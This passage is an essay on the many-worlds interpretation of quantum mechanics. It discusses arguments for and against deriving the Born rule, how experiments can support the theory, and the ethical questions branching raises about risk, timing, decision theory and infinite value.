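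Wallace's defence applies here too. The successors who win nothing in B would like to play A, so an agent who prefers B to C must want to stop them. Ordinary decision theory makes a similar assumption, the sure-thing principle, under which a circumstance should not affect the choice between two acts if both have the same result in it. Its defenders can argue that, in a single world, results that never happen make no difference to anyone, but an Everettian cannot argue this because the people in the other branches exist. Someone who cares about fairness among successors therefore has a reason to consider all the branches together. Diachronic consistency here looks more like a view about how to care for successors than a condition of being able to act.

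Mandolesi also argues that the case for branching indifference is circular. Wallace says an agent should not mind branching that leaves every successor's reward unchanged. If "reward" means a prize such as cash, this does not follow, since the agent might care about something besides prizes. If it means everything the agent cares about, the claim that branching leaves the reward unchanged already assumes that the agent does not care about branching.

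Wallace can still argue that nobody could act on such a preference. Mandolesi answers that some measure affected by branching might still exist, such as an average of the number of branches over a range of reasonable grains. He only suggests this and does not show that it gives stable results. Until someone does, Wallace has a good practical case for ignoring branching, although he has not shown that caring about it would be a mistake.

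### Getting probability out of a theory without chances

Adlam and Barandes (2026), in *Against Many Worlds*, argue that no version of the many-worlds theory can account for the Born rule. They say a physical theory can obtain such a rule in three ways: by postulating it, by deducing it from the theory's other postulates using reasonable principles, or by induction from past results.

One objection to postulating the Born rule in many-worlds is that branches do not appear in the theory's basic laws. Similarly, physicists who had derived the existence of tables from chemistry could not simply stipulate that the tables were yellow. This counts against Vaidman, who, as Ridley explains, adds a postulate that degrees of belief should follow branch weight. The objection does not apply to collapse theories, whose basic laws include chances, or to Wallace, who deduces the rule instead of postulating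 it.

Adlam and Barandes object to deducing probabilities, citing the philosopher John Norton's view that nobody can reach a conclusion about probabilities from premises that contain none. Wallace's theorem does not quite have that form, because its premises and conclusion both concern what a rational agent prefers. The same point answers Ridley, who finds it suspicious to derive a physical law from rules about rationality. The weights already come from the physics, and the theorem concerns how people should use them. Whether the weights should then be called "probabilities" is a further question.

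Adlam and Barandes think we cannot use the symmetries of the quantum state to work out what to expect, because nothing selects one branch over another. If 43 of the 100 marbles in a jar are red, 43% is only a fraction until somebody picks a marble. Similarly, a round dartboard looks the same however one turns it, but we can't infer anything from that about where a dart will land unless the thrower favours no direction. They argue that the many-worlds theory has no equivalent of the thrower.

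The dartboard argument is strong against anyone who goes straight from symmetry to equal likelihood, as Wallace does in his short answer to Wiblin. It is weaker against his full proof, which does not involve predicting where a dart will land. Suppose darts are certain to hit every sector, and a player must decide what prize to put on each. If two arrangements of prizes lead to the same final state, the player has no reason to prefer either, whether or not anyone selects a sector. Wallace uses symmetry in this way to derive a rule for weighing outcomes that all occur. The dartboard example shows that this is not yet a rule about which outcome to expect.

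### Why be rational?

Adlam and Barandes next ask why anyone should obey the axioms. The usual reason for being rational is that it makes success more likely, but an Everettian cannot give this reason before deriving a notion of likelihood. Some agents also break every rule of good sense and still prosper in some branches. Adlam and Barandes call them "Costanza agents", after the character in the television comedy *Seinfeld* who succeeds by doing the opposite of what he thinks best.

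Wallace defends his axioms by saying that without them nobody could form plans and carry them out, not by saying that they lead to success. This is convincing for some axioms. Someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X has no settled basis for choosing among the three. It is less convincing for diachronic consistency, since a person who prefers Mandolesi's bet B to bet C can still make plans and act on them.

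Single-world theories face a version of this question too. A casino visitor who ignores the odds may still win, and telling him that following them will probably make him more money will persuade him only if he already cares about what is probable. As with the Principal Principle, Adlam and Barandes ask Everettians for a justification that nobody else has.

In a single world, however, only one of the possible results will happen, and each result's probability is how confident people should be that it will happen. For an Everettian who thinks that nothing is uncertain before a measurement, there is no question of which result will happen. The question returns if Saunders is right that a person about to branch should be uncertain which successor they will become. Adlam and Barandes reply that even if this view makes sense of uncertainty, it gives no reason to measure that uncertainty by branch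 weight.

### Branches of very small weight

Some defenders of the Born rule argue that anyone who departs from it will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Adlam and Barandes object that the loss is not guaranteed, because in some branches of very small weight the bookmaker does not carry out the scheme. Dismissing those branches as improbable would assume that low weight means low probability, which the argument is meant to prove.

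This objection does not apply to Wallace's formal proof, which is a representation theorem rather than a Dutch book argument. The theorem shows what form preferences must take if they satisfy certain axioms, and it does not depend on anyone losing money.

Small branches cause another problem for the proof. Mandolesi imagines a bet on an electron prepared as "up", which pays $1,000 on up and costs $1,000,000 on down. Every successor would win if the preparation were perfect, but nobody can prepare an electron perfectly, so the agent loses a million dollars in some branches of tiny total weight. Under the Born rule, the agent should ignore these branches if their weight is small enough. But until the proof is complete, the agent has no reason to think that a branch of small weight matters little.

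Wallace addresses this with his continuity axioms, arguing that no physically possible agent could distinguish acts that differ so slightly. Mandolesi replies that if agents cannot distinguish such acts, they might have no usable preferences, because slight disturbances can add a branch with almost any outcome to any act.

Adlam and Barandes explain why Everettians cannot justify ignoring low-weight branches as an ordinary approximation. An astronomer who treats a slightly flattened planet as a sphere can use Newton's theory to calculate how much this changes what people observe. An Everettian who drops a branch of tiny weight cannot do the same until they know how weight relates to observation. The same problem may arise in defining the branches. Physicists say that decohered branches no longer noticeably interfere because the remaining interference has a very small amplitude, but Mandolesi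 reports the worry that calling it negligible already relies on the Born rule. Wallace maintains that decoherence can explain branching without probabilities. He could add that a tiny disturbance barely changes the quantum state, which is a physical fact and not a judgement of likelihood. That makes his axiom natural, but it does not show that the people in a low-weight branch matter less.

The proof also requires agents to be able to erase every trace of a result, yet branches stay apart because their surroundings keep records of what happened. Mandolesi thinks these two claims conflict. Wallace notes that decision theory often concerns choices nobody will ever face. For example, he has a preference between running the World Bank and being second in command of al-Qaeda. This helps, since no physical law strictly forbids erasure. But it fits awkwardly with his defence of the other axioms,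 where he insists that a rational strategy must be one that people could physically carry out.

### Whether experiments can support the theory

Wallace's theorem is about an agent who already believes the many-worlds theory and knows the branch weights, so it leaves open how experimental results can support a theory in which every possible run of results occurs in some branch.

Hilary Greaves and the philosopher Wayne Myrvold addressed the problem in the 2010 collection *Many Worlds?* with an account of evidence that does not assume in advance whether the universe branches. On their account, statistics support a branching theory in the same way they support a theory of chance, with branch weights in place of probabilities. Suppose one theory gives "left" a weight of 0.36, another gives it 0.5, and 100 measurements produce 36 lefts. The first theory assigns the exact sequence of results about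 53 times as much weight as the second, so someone who began undecided between the two should now favour the first by about 53 to 1.

Meir Hemmo and Itamar Pitowsky object to strategies of this kind because anyone who adopts one knows in advance that it will mislead some of their successors. Wallace replies with an example in which the British government says it puts one person in ten million, chosen at random, under open surveillance, and sceptics say it watches tens of thousands. Anyone who finds themselves under surveillance should conclude that the government is lying. This reasoning is sound, even though it will mislead five or six people if the government is telling the truth.

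The story shows that a good rule can be certain to mislead somebody. But those five or six people are a small fraction of Britain's population, and there is no similar way to count branches. Wallace's other example is closer to the many-worlds case. If space is infinite, as he thinks observations suggest, then somewhere there are people just like us whose experiments have systematically misled them, and there is no simple way to count them either. Adlam and Barandes could accept this comparison, because they think similar problems affect theories of a cosmological multiverse.

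Albert presses the problem of observers in "maverick" branches, where the Born rule's statistics fail. Ridley reports a reply by Kelvin McQueen and Vaidman that such observers can still look at other things the Born rule predicts, such as rates of nuclear decay or the blue of the sky. This would correct someone misled by a single unlucky experiment, but there are also branches where those other phenomena deviate from the Born rule's predictions, and it would not help observers there.

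Adlam and Barandes also reject a third route to the Born rule, induction. In a single world, scientists cannot prove that the future will resemble the past, but they can assume it, and the assumption may be true. In a branching world, an observer who has seen Born-rule frequencies so far will have successors who see every possible continuation, so the assumption that all of them will keep seeing the same regularities is false. An Everettian can reply that, according to the theory, the successors who see something else have very little total weight. That is reassuring only if weight should guide belief, so the reply needs Greaves and Myrvold's account or something like it.

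If the argument failed, the damage would extend beyond betting. If branch weights should not guide belief, people who accept the many-worlds theory have no reason to treat the results of past experiments as evidence for quantum mechanics, and so lose their main reason for believing in many worlds.

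## What branching changes in ethics and expected value

When Wiblin invited questions from listeners, they repeatedly asked whether many worlds should change what they do. In Wiblin and Harris, Wallace answers that it mostly shouldn't, for the same reason that it doesn't affect bets. If an act brings a benefit worth 5 units of utility but has a 1% chance of killing someone, an outcome worth −1,000, its expected utility is 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −5.05. The expected utility is the same if the 1% is instead the total weight of the branches in which someone dies.

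Wallace adds that if many-worlds is true, it has always been true, so people who weighed probabilities were weighing branches without knowing it. He compares this to the discovery that the stars are suns. That discovery transformed people's picture of the universe and in the long run affected their ethics, but cheating on a partner or letting a child starve did not become any more acceptable.

How persuasive this is depends on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could justify them. If ethics grew out of human life and nobody can justify it from outside, a better description of the physics need not change it, since human life has always been quantum-mechanical. But someone who tries to work out ethics from first principles may have started from a badly wrong picture of the universe. Wallace, who says he has no developed metaethics, accepts that such a person might have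 to revise a great deal.

*Morality in a branching universe* (Miller, 2006) argues that a branching theory could change ethics enough to create a duty to procreate. In the theory it discusses, by the philosopher Storrs McCall, all possible futures already exist and all but one vanish as time passes. A woman who decides not to conceive a child therefore causes children on future branches to vanish. The argument does not apply to Everett's theory, where no branch vanishes, but it shows that a moral rule can depend on whether merely possible people are real.

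The 2024 forum post *ethical implications of the quantum multiverse* agrees with Wallace about decisions but suggests that feelings might change. Someone who regrets choosing one good option over another, or who develops cancer, might take comfort in the branches where things went differently. By the same reasoning, someone who narrowly escapes an accident has to accept that in some branches they did not.

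### Risk and the lucky drunk driver

If someone drives home drunk and nothing bad happens, many worlds implies that the same drive killed somebody in other branches, and Wallace says the suffering there is no less real. He concedes that the driver might therefore come to see such harms as much worse. He has not noticed this change in himself, and he thinks anyone who had thought clearly about unlikely disasters would already have been very worried about them.

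In *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation May Not Have Significant Ethical Implications*, Vinding quotes the philosopher David Pearce, who wants everyone to drive "ultracautiously" to injure people in as few branches as possible. Vinding replies that extreme caution can do harm too. An ambulance driver who never went above walking pace would hit almost nobody, but patients would die in branches of much greater total weight.

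The Born rule theorem is compatible with Wallace's concession because it does not fix how bad a death is. Suppose driving home is worth 5 units more than taking a taxi, but kills someone on branches of total weight 0.001. If a death is worth −1,000, the expected value of driving relative to the taxi is 0.999 × 5 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 3.995, so driving is better. If the driver now values a death at −10,000, the result is −5.005 and the taxi is better. But the driver must apply the new value everywhere, and so must also be willing to give up ten times as much to prevent a death that is otherwise certain.

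The theorem does not allow an agent to keep the value of a death fixed while giving small weights extra importance. For example, an agent might multiply any weight below 0.05 by ten. A measurement will put successors of total weight 0.1 in danger, and a tenth of them, by weight, will die unless they take a precaution with a value of −500. The deaths have a total weight of 0.01, which the agent counts as 0.1, so at −1,000 each they come to −100. The precaution comes to 0.1 × −500 = −50, so the agent wants the successors to take it. But for the successors in danger, death has a weight of 0.1, which is too large to be multiplied. The risk of death therefore comes to −100 for them and the precaution to −500, so they refuse it. This conflict between the agent and the successors violates diachronic consistency.

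Wiblin also asks about absolute prohibitions, such as a rule that killing is infinitely bad. Wallace answers that nobody could follow this rule in a single world either, because almost any action has a tiny chance of killing someone. Supporters of the rule already have to settle for keeping that chance low, and an Everettian can instead keep the total weight of the branches in which someone dies low. The physicist Sean Carroll argues that branching makes no difference to moral theories that judge acts by rules rather than consequences, in *If You Existed in Multiple Universes*, Lit Hub's extract from his book *Something Deeply Hidden*.

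### Harm that is certain to happen

In 2021, Wallace said that little had been written on these questions because few people are both philosophers of physics and ethicists. The most developed dissent, Price's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008), asks why anyone cares less about unlikely harm. Price answers that the harm probably won't happen, and a victim who never exists needs no concern. On the many-worlds theory the victim does exist, so this reason no longer applies. That is a serious problem for Wallace's remark that people were weighing branches all along, because even if they were, their reason for neglecting the unlikely ones was false.

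Price imagines that a shark has bitten off his right leg at Bondi Beach. A clinic offers to make a mirror-image copy of his left leg and attach it, with a small risk that he will lose the left leg too, and he accepts. He then learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, leaving a twin with no legs. Price is much less happy with this plan, even when told that the twin will wake up in another branch of very low weight. Even *Set Theory and Many Worlds* (2023), which identifies branch weight with objective probability, admits that such cases give pause.

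Price's just ruler would keep each of a person's successors across the branches above some minimum. Price also questions whether making some people better off and nobody worse off is always an improvement. A parent could leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the last, and many people would think the unequal division worse. Price thinks rationality concerns how people pursue what they want, not what they should want. He argues that if all the branches are real, people can have preferences about how good and bad fortune are spread across them, and rationality does not require the axioms that exclude such preferences.

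The inheritance example is less convincing for branches than for families. The seventh child can find out what the others received and has to live with them, whereas people in different branches never meet. Carroll describes an experiment that will give everyone either a large benefit or a small one. Someone who cared only about equality would approve of it in a single world but might object if both results occurred, each in a separate branch. Carroll doubts that inequality between branches should matter much.

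A guaranteed minimum is more appealing, but nobody can provide one. If Price refuses the operation, there will still be branches in which he falls on his crutches and dies. Whatever he does, some successor will end up below the minimum. He could try to keep the weight of those branches small, but that would mean accepting that weight matters. Price's question was why it should matter, and Wallace can answer that only for people who accept his axioms.

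### Whether later events matter more

Wiblin wondered whether branching gives people a reason to do unpleasant things first. Suppose a week of work is worth −1, a week of leisure is worth +1, and the number of branches doubles every week. The first week has one branch and the second has two, each with a weight of 1/2.

| Order | Total if every branch counts fully | Total by weight |
|---|---|---|
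| Work, then leisure | −1 + 2 × 1 = 1 | −1 + 2 × 1/2 × 1 = 0 |
| Leisure, then work | 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1 | 1 + 2 × 1/2 × (−1) = 0 |

Counting per branch therefore favours working first, while counting by weight favours neither order.

The forum post *Ethics in Many Worlds* argues for taking the first method seriously. In one example, a person can book a five-hour spa session today or a two-hour session in ten days. If branches double every day, there will be 1,024 in ten days, so the later session produces 2,048 hours of enjoyment instead of 5. A half-hour dental procedure in ten days would cause 512 hours of discomfort, so it would be better to spend all of today in the dentist's chair. The post adds that even a small credence in many worlds would lead to similar conclusions. With a credence of 1%, a delay of thirty days would still multiply the expected value by more than ten million.

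One of Wallace's replies is that a growing total would only rescale utility. If people began to measure happiness in thousandths of a unit, nobody would think there was a thousand times more of it. This is correct when the same factor applies to every option. If two acts are worth 3 and 2 in each of 1,024 branches, their totals are 3,072 and 2,048, so the first is still better. The same reasoning addresses a listener's fear that actions matter less as branches get thinner, since dividing both values by 1,024 doesn't change their order either. But in the example of work and leisure, the factor is 1 in the first week and 2 in the second. Rescaling can't remove that difference, so Wallace needs his other replies.

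Wallace considers whether it is worse to kick a kitten now or in ten minutes. If he kicks it now, one David kicks one kitten, and a million branches then form. If he waits, a million Davids kick a million kittens. Wallace says the timing doesn't matter, because either way he ends up having kicked a kitten in a million branches. His argument works if one judges whole histories. Both final branches in Wiblin's example contain a week of work and a week of leisure, so each is worth 0 whichever week comes first. But someone who counts experiences as they happen will say that one kitten suffered in the first case and a million in the second.

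How many times the early kick happened depends on how one describes branching. It happened once if one David became a million, but a million times if a million Davids with identical pasts were there from the start and later diverged. Vinding prefers to say that the worlds were always there, and concludes that later events do not matter more. *Ethics in Many Worlds* objects with the example of a conscious computer. Engineers split each of its wires in two, producing two working computers, but it would be strange to say that the original had contained two minds all along. Wallace thinks the physics fits either description.

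His main reply is that the number of branches is undefined. The post answers that people have imprecise boundaries too, and they still matter. The comparison is loose, because imprecise boundaries hardly affect a count of people, whereas a finer grain can turn ten branches into a thousand. But vagueness alone doesn't defeat the argument, since later branches could outnumber earlier ones at every reasonable grain. A bigger problem is that nobody has to describe branching as an increase, and the total weight is the same on either description.

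Carroll imagines a machine that repeatedly measures the spins of electrons, branching the universe each time. If every branch counted fully and the universe contained more good than bad, switching on the machine would be the best thing anyone had ever done, though nobody would notice any effect. He prefers to multiply each branch's utility by its weight, just as physicists must weight each branch's energy to keep the total constant. Wallace's point that nobody can control the amount of branching applies here too.

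Energy may be a poor guide to value, because people in a low-weight branch do not have fainter experiences. A commenter on *Ethics in Many Worlds* suggests that weight is more like the number of people who have an experience, which affects the total value but not how the experience feels. This view is consistent, but it assumes that weight should affect value in the same way as the number of people, and Price questions that assumption.

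Another way to stop value from multiplying is to say that exact copies of an experience add no value. Most branching leaves people's experiences unchanged. Wallace gives the example of a Geiger counter in a Chinese laboratory, which constantly branches the world without noticeably affecting him. The post *the ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* describes a tension between this view and many worlds. One difficulty is that a person who ignored copies altogether would have no reason to prefer a weight of 0.99 on a good outcome to a weight of 0.01, since the good experience occurs somewhere in both cases.

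### Choices that other branches share

If quantum mechanics holds exactly, nobody in one branch can affect another. Wallace says that quantum mechanics alone would allow extremely advanced aliens to put a bubble around the Milky Way and make the branches inside it interfere, although other parts of physics rule this out. Even in that scenario, the aliens would be acting from outside the branching, and people inside one branch could not affect another.

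A choice can still be evidence about other branches. Someone who kicks a kitten learns that very similar people elsewhere probably did too. Agents who follow causal decision theory judge an act by what it would cause, while those who follow evidential decision theory judge it by what they should expect to be true if they do it.

Wallace explains the difference with a game for 1,000 very similar people, each of whom can pay $1. If at least 800 pay, all 1,000 receive $100.

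| How many of the other 999 pay | Result of paying | Result of not paying |
|---|---|---|
| 798 or fewer | −$1 | $0 |
| Exactly 799 | $99 | $0 |
| 800 or more | $99 | $100 |

A player's own dollar affects the prize only if exactly 799 others pay, which is very unlikely, so causal decision theory recommends keeping the dollar. Evidential decision theory takes into account that similar people tend to choose alike. Suppose a player who pays should be 95% confident that enough others will pay, and a player who doesn't should be 5% confident. Paying is then worth 0.95 × 100 − 1 = $94, and not paying is worth 0.05 × 100 = $5.

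People in different branches cannot play this game together, because the prize in each branch would have to depend on what people did in the others, and that would require the branches to interfere. Kicking a kitten hurts the kitten in that branch, however many kittens suffer in other branches. Wallace therefore thinks the causal and evidential theories lead to the same choice here, though he says he had hardly considered the question before.

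His argument works for someone who cares equally about everybody. Suppose a gift takes 1 unit of welfare from the giver and gives somebody else 2, and that choosing to give is a sure sign of the same choice in 999 other branches of equal weight. The gift has a net value of 1 in the giver's own branch and 1,000 across all the branches, so causal and evidential decision theory both recommend it. Now suppose the giver counts their own welfare ten times as much as anyone else's, and regards counterparts in other branches as separate people, as Carroll recommends. The gift in the giver's own branch is then worth 2 − 10 = −8, so causal decision theory recommends against it. The other 999 gifts are worth 2 − 1 = 1 each, which brings the total to 991, so evidential decision theory still recommends giving. The theories can therefore disagree without a joint payoff if the agent cares about strangers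 in other branches but cares more about themselves.

### Infinite value

Adding up value stops being useful if the total is infinite. *The Disconcerting Many-Worlds Theory* (2019) describes someone who can spend $100 on a pleasure worth 1 unit or give it to a charity that will produce 100 units with it. If the universe already contains infinite happiness, the total is infinite either way. Knutzen argues in *Every History* that if the universe is infinite then, on realistic assumptions, every physically possible history occurs and nothing anyone does affects the moral quality of the whole. Knutzen concludes that principles about promoting value should apply only to a limited part of the world.

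Wallace suspects that many worlds does not make this problem worse, because the physics gives each branch a weight. Any weights given to infinitely many identical Earths would be arbitrary, because nothing distinguishes one Earth from another. Branch weights add up to one, so infinitely many branches cannot all have the same weight above zero. If infinitely many branches have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and each contains 10 units of value, the weighted total is 10. An act that adds 1 unit in every branch raises the total to 11, so acts can be compared again.

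The physicist Adrian Kent objects in *One world versus many* (2009) that maximising weighted utility is not a well-defined strategy. For example, if the same branches have utilities of −3, −9, −27 and so on, they contribute −1.5, −2.25, −3.375 and so on, and the sum has no finite value. Wallace's continuity axioms exclude this case because, if utilities had no limit, a tiny change in weight could reverse any preference. Kent also points out that a single branch with a weight of 10^−25 and a utility of −10^30 would contribute −100,000, outweighing small gains everywhere else. The axioms allow this, but in a single world a disaster with that utility and a probability of 10^−25 would have the same effect on expected utility.

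If space is infinite, the value inside a single branch may be infinite too. Weighting the branches does not help in that case, because half of an infinite amount is still infinite.

Even when the weighted total is finite, the claim that value should follow weight needs an argument. Wallace says the weights give at least a formal justification for treating some branches as more important than others, and that whether this is a real justification "just brings us back to the probability problem". Anyone who rejects his argument for the Born rule needs another reason to think that a branch of weight 1/4 matters half as much as one of weight 1/2.
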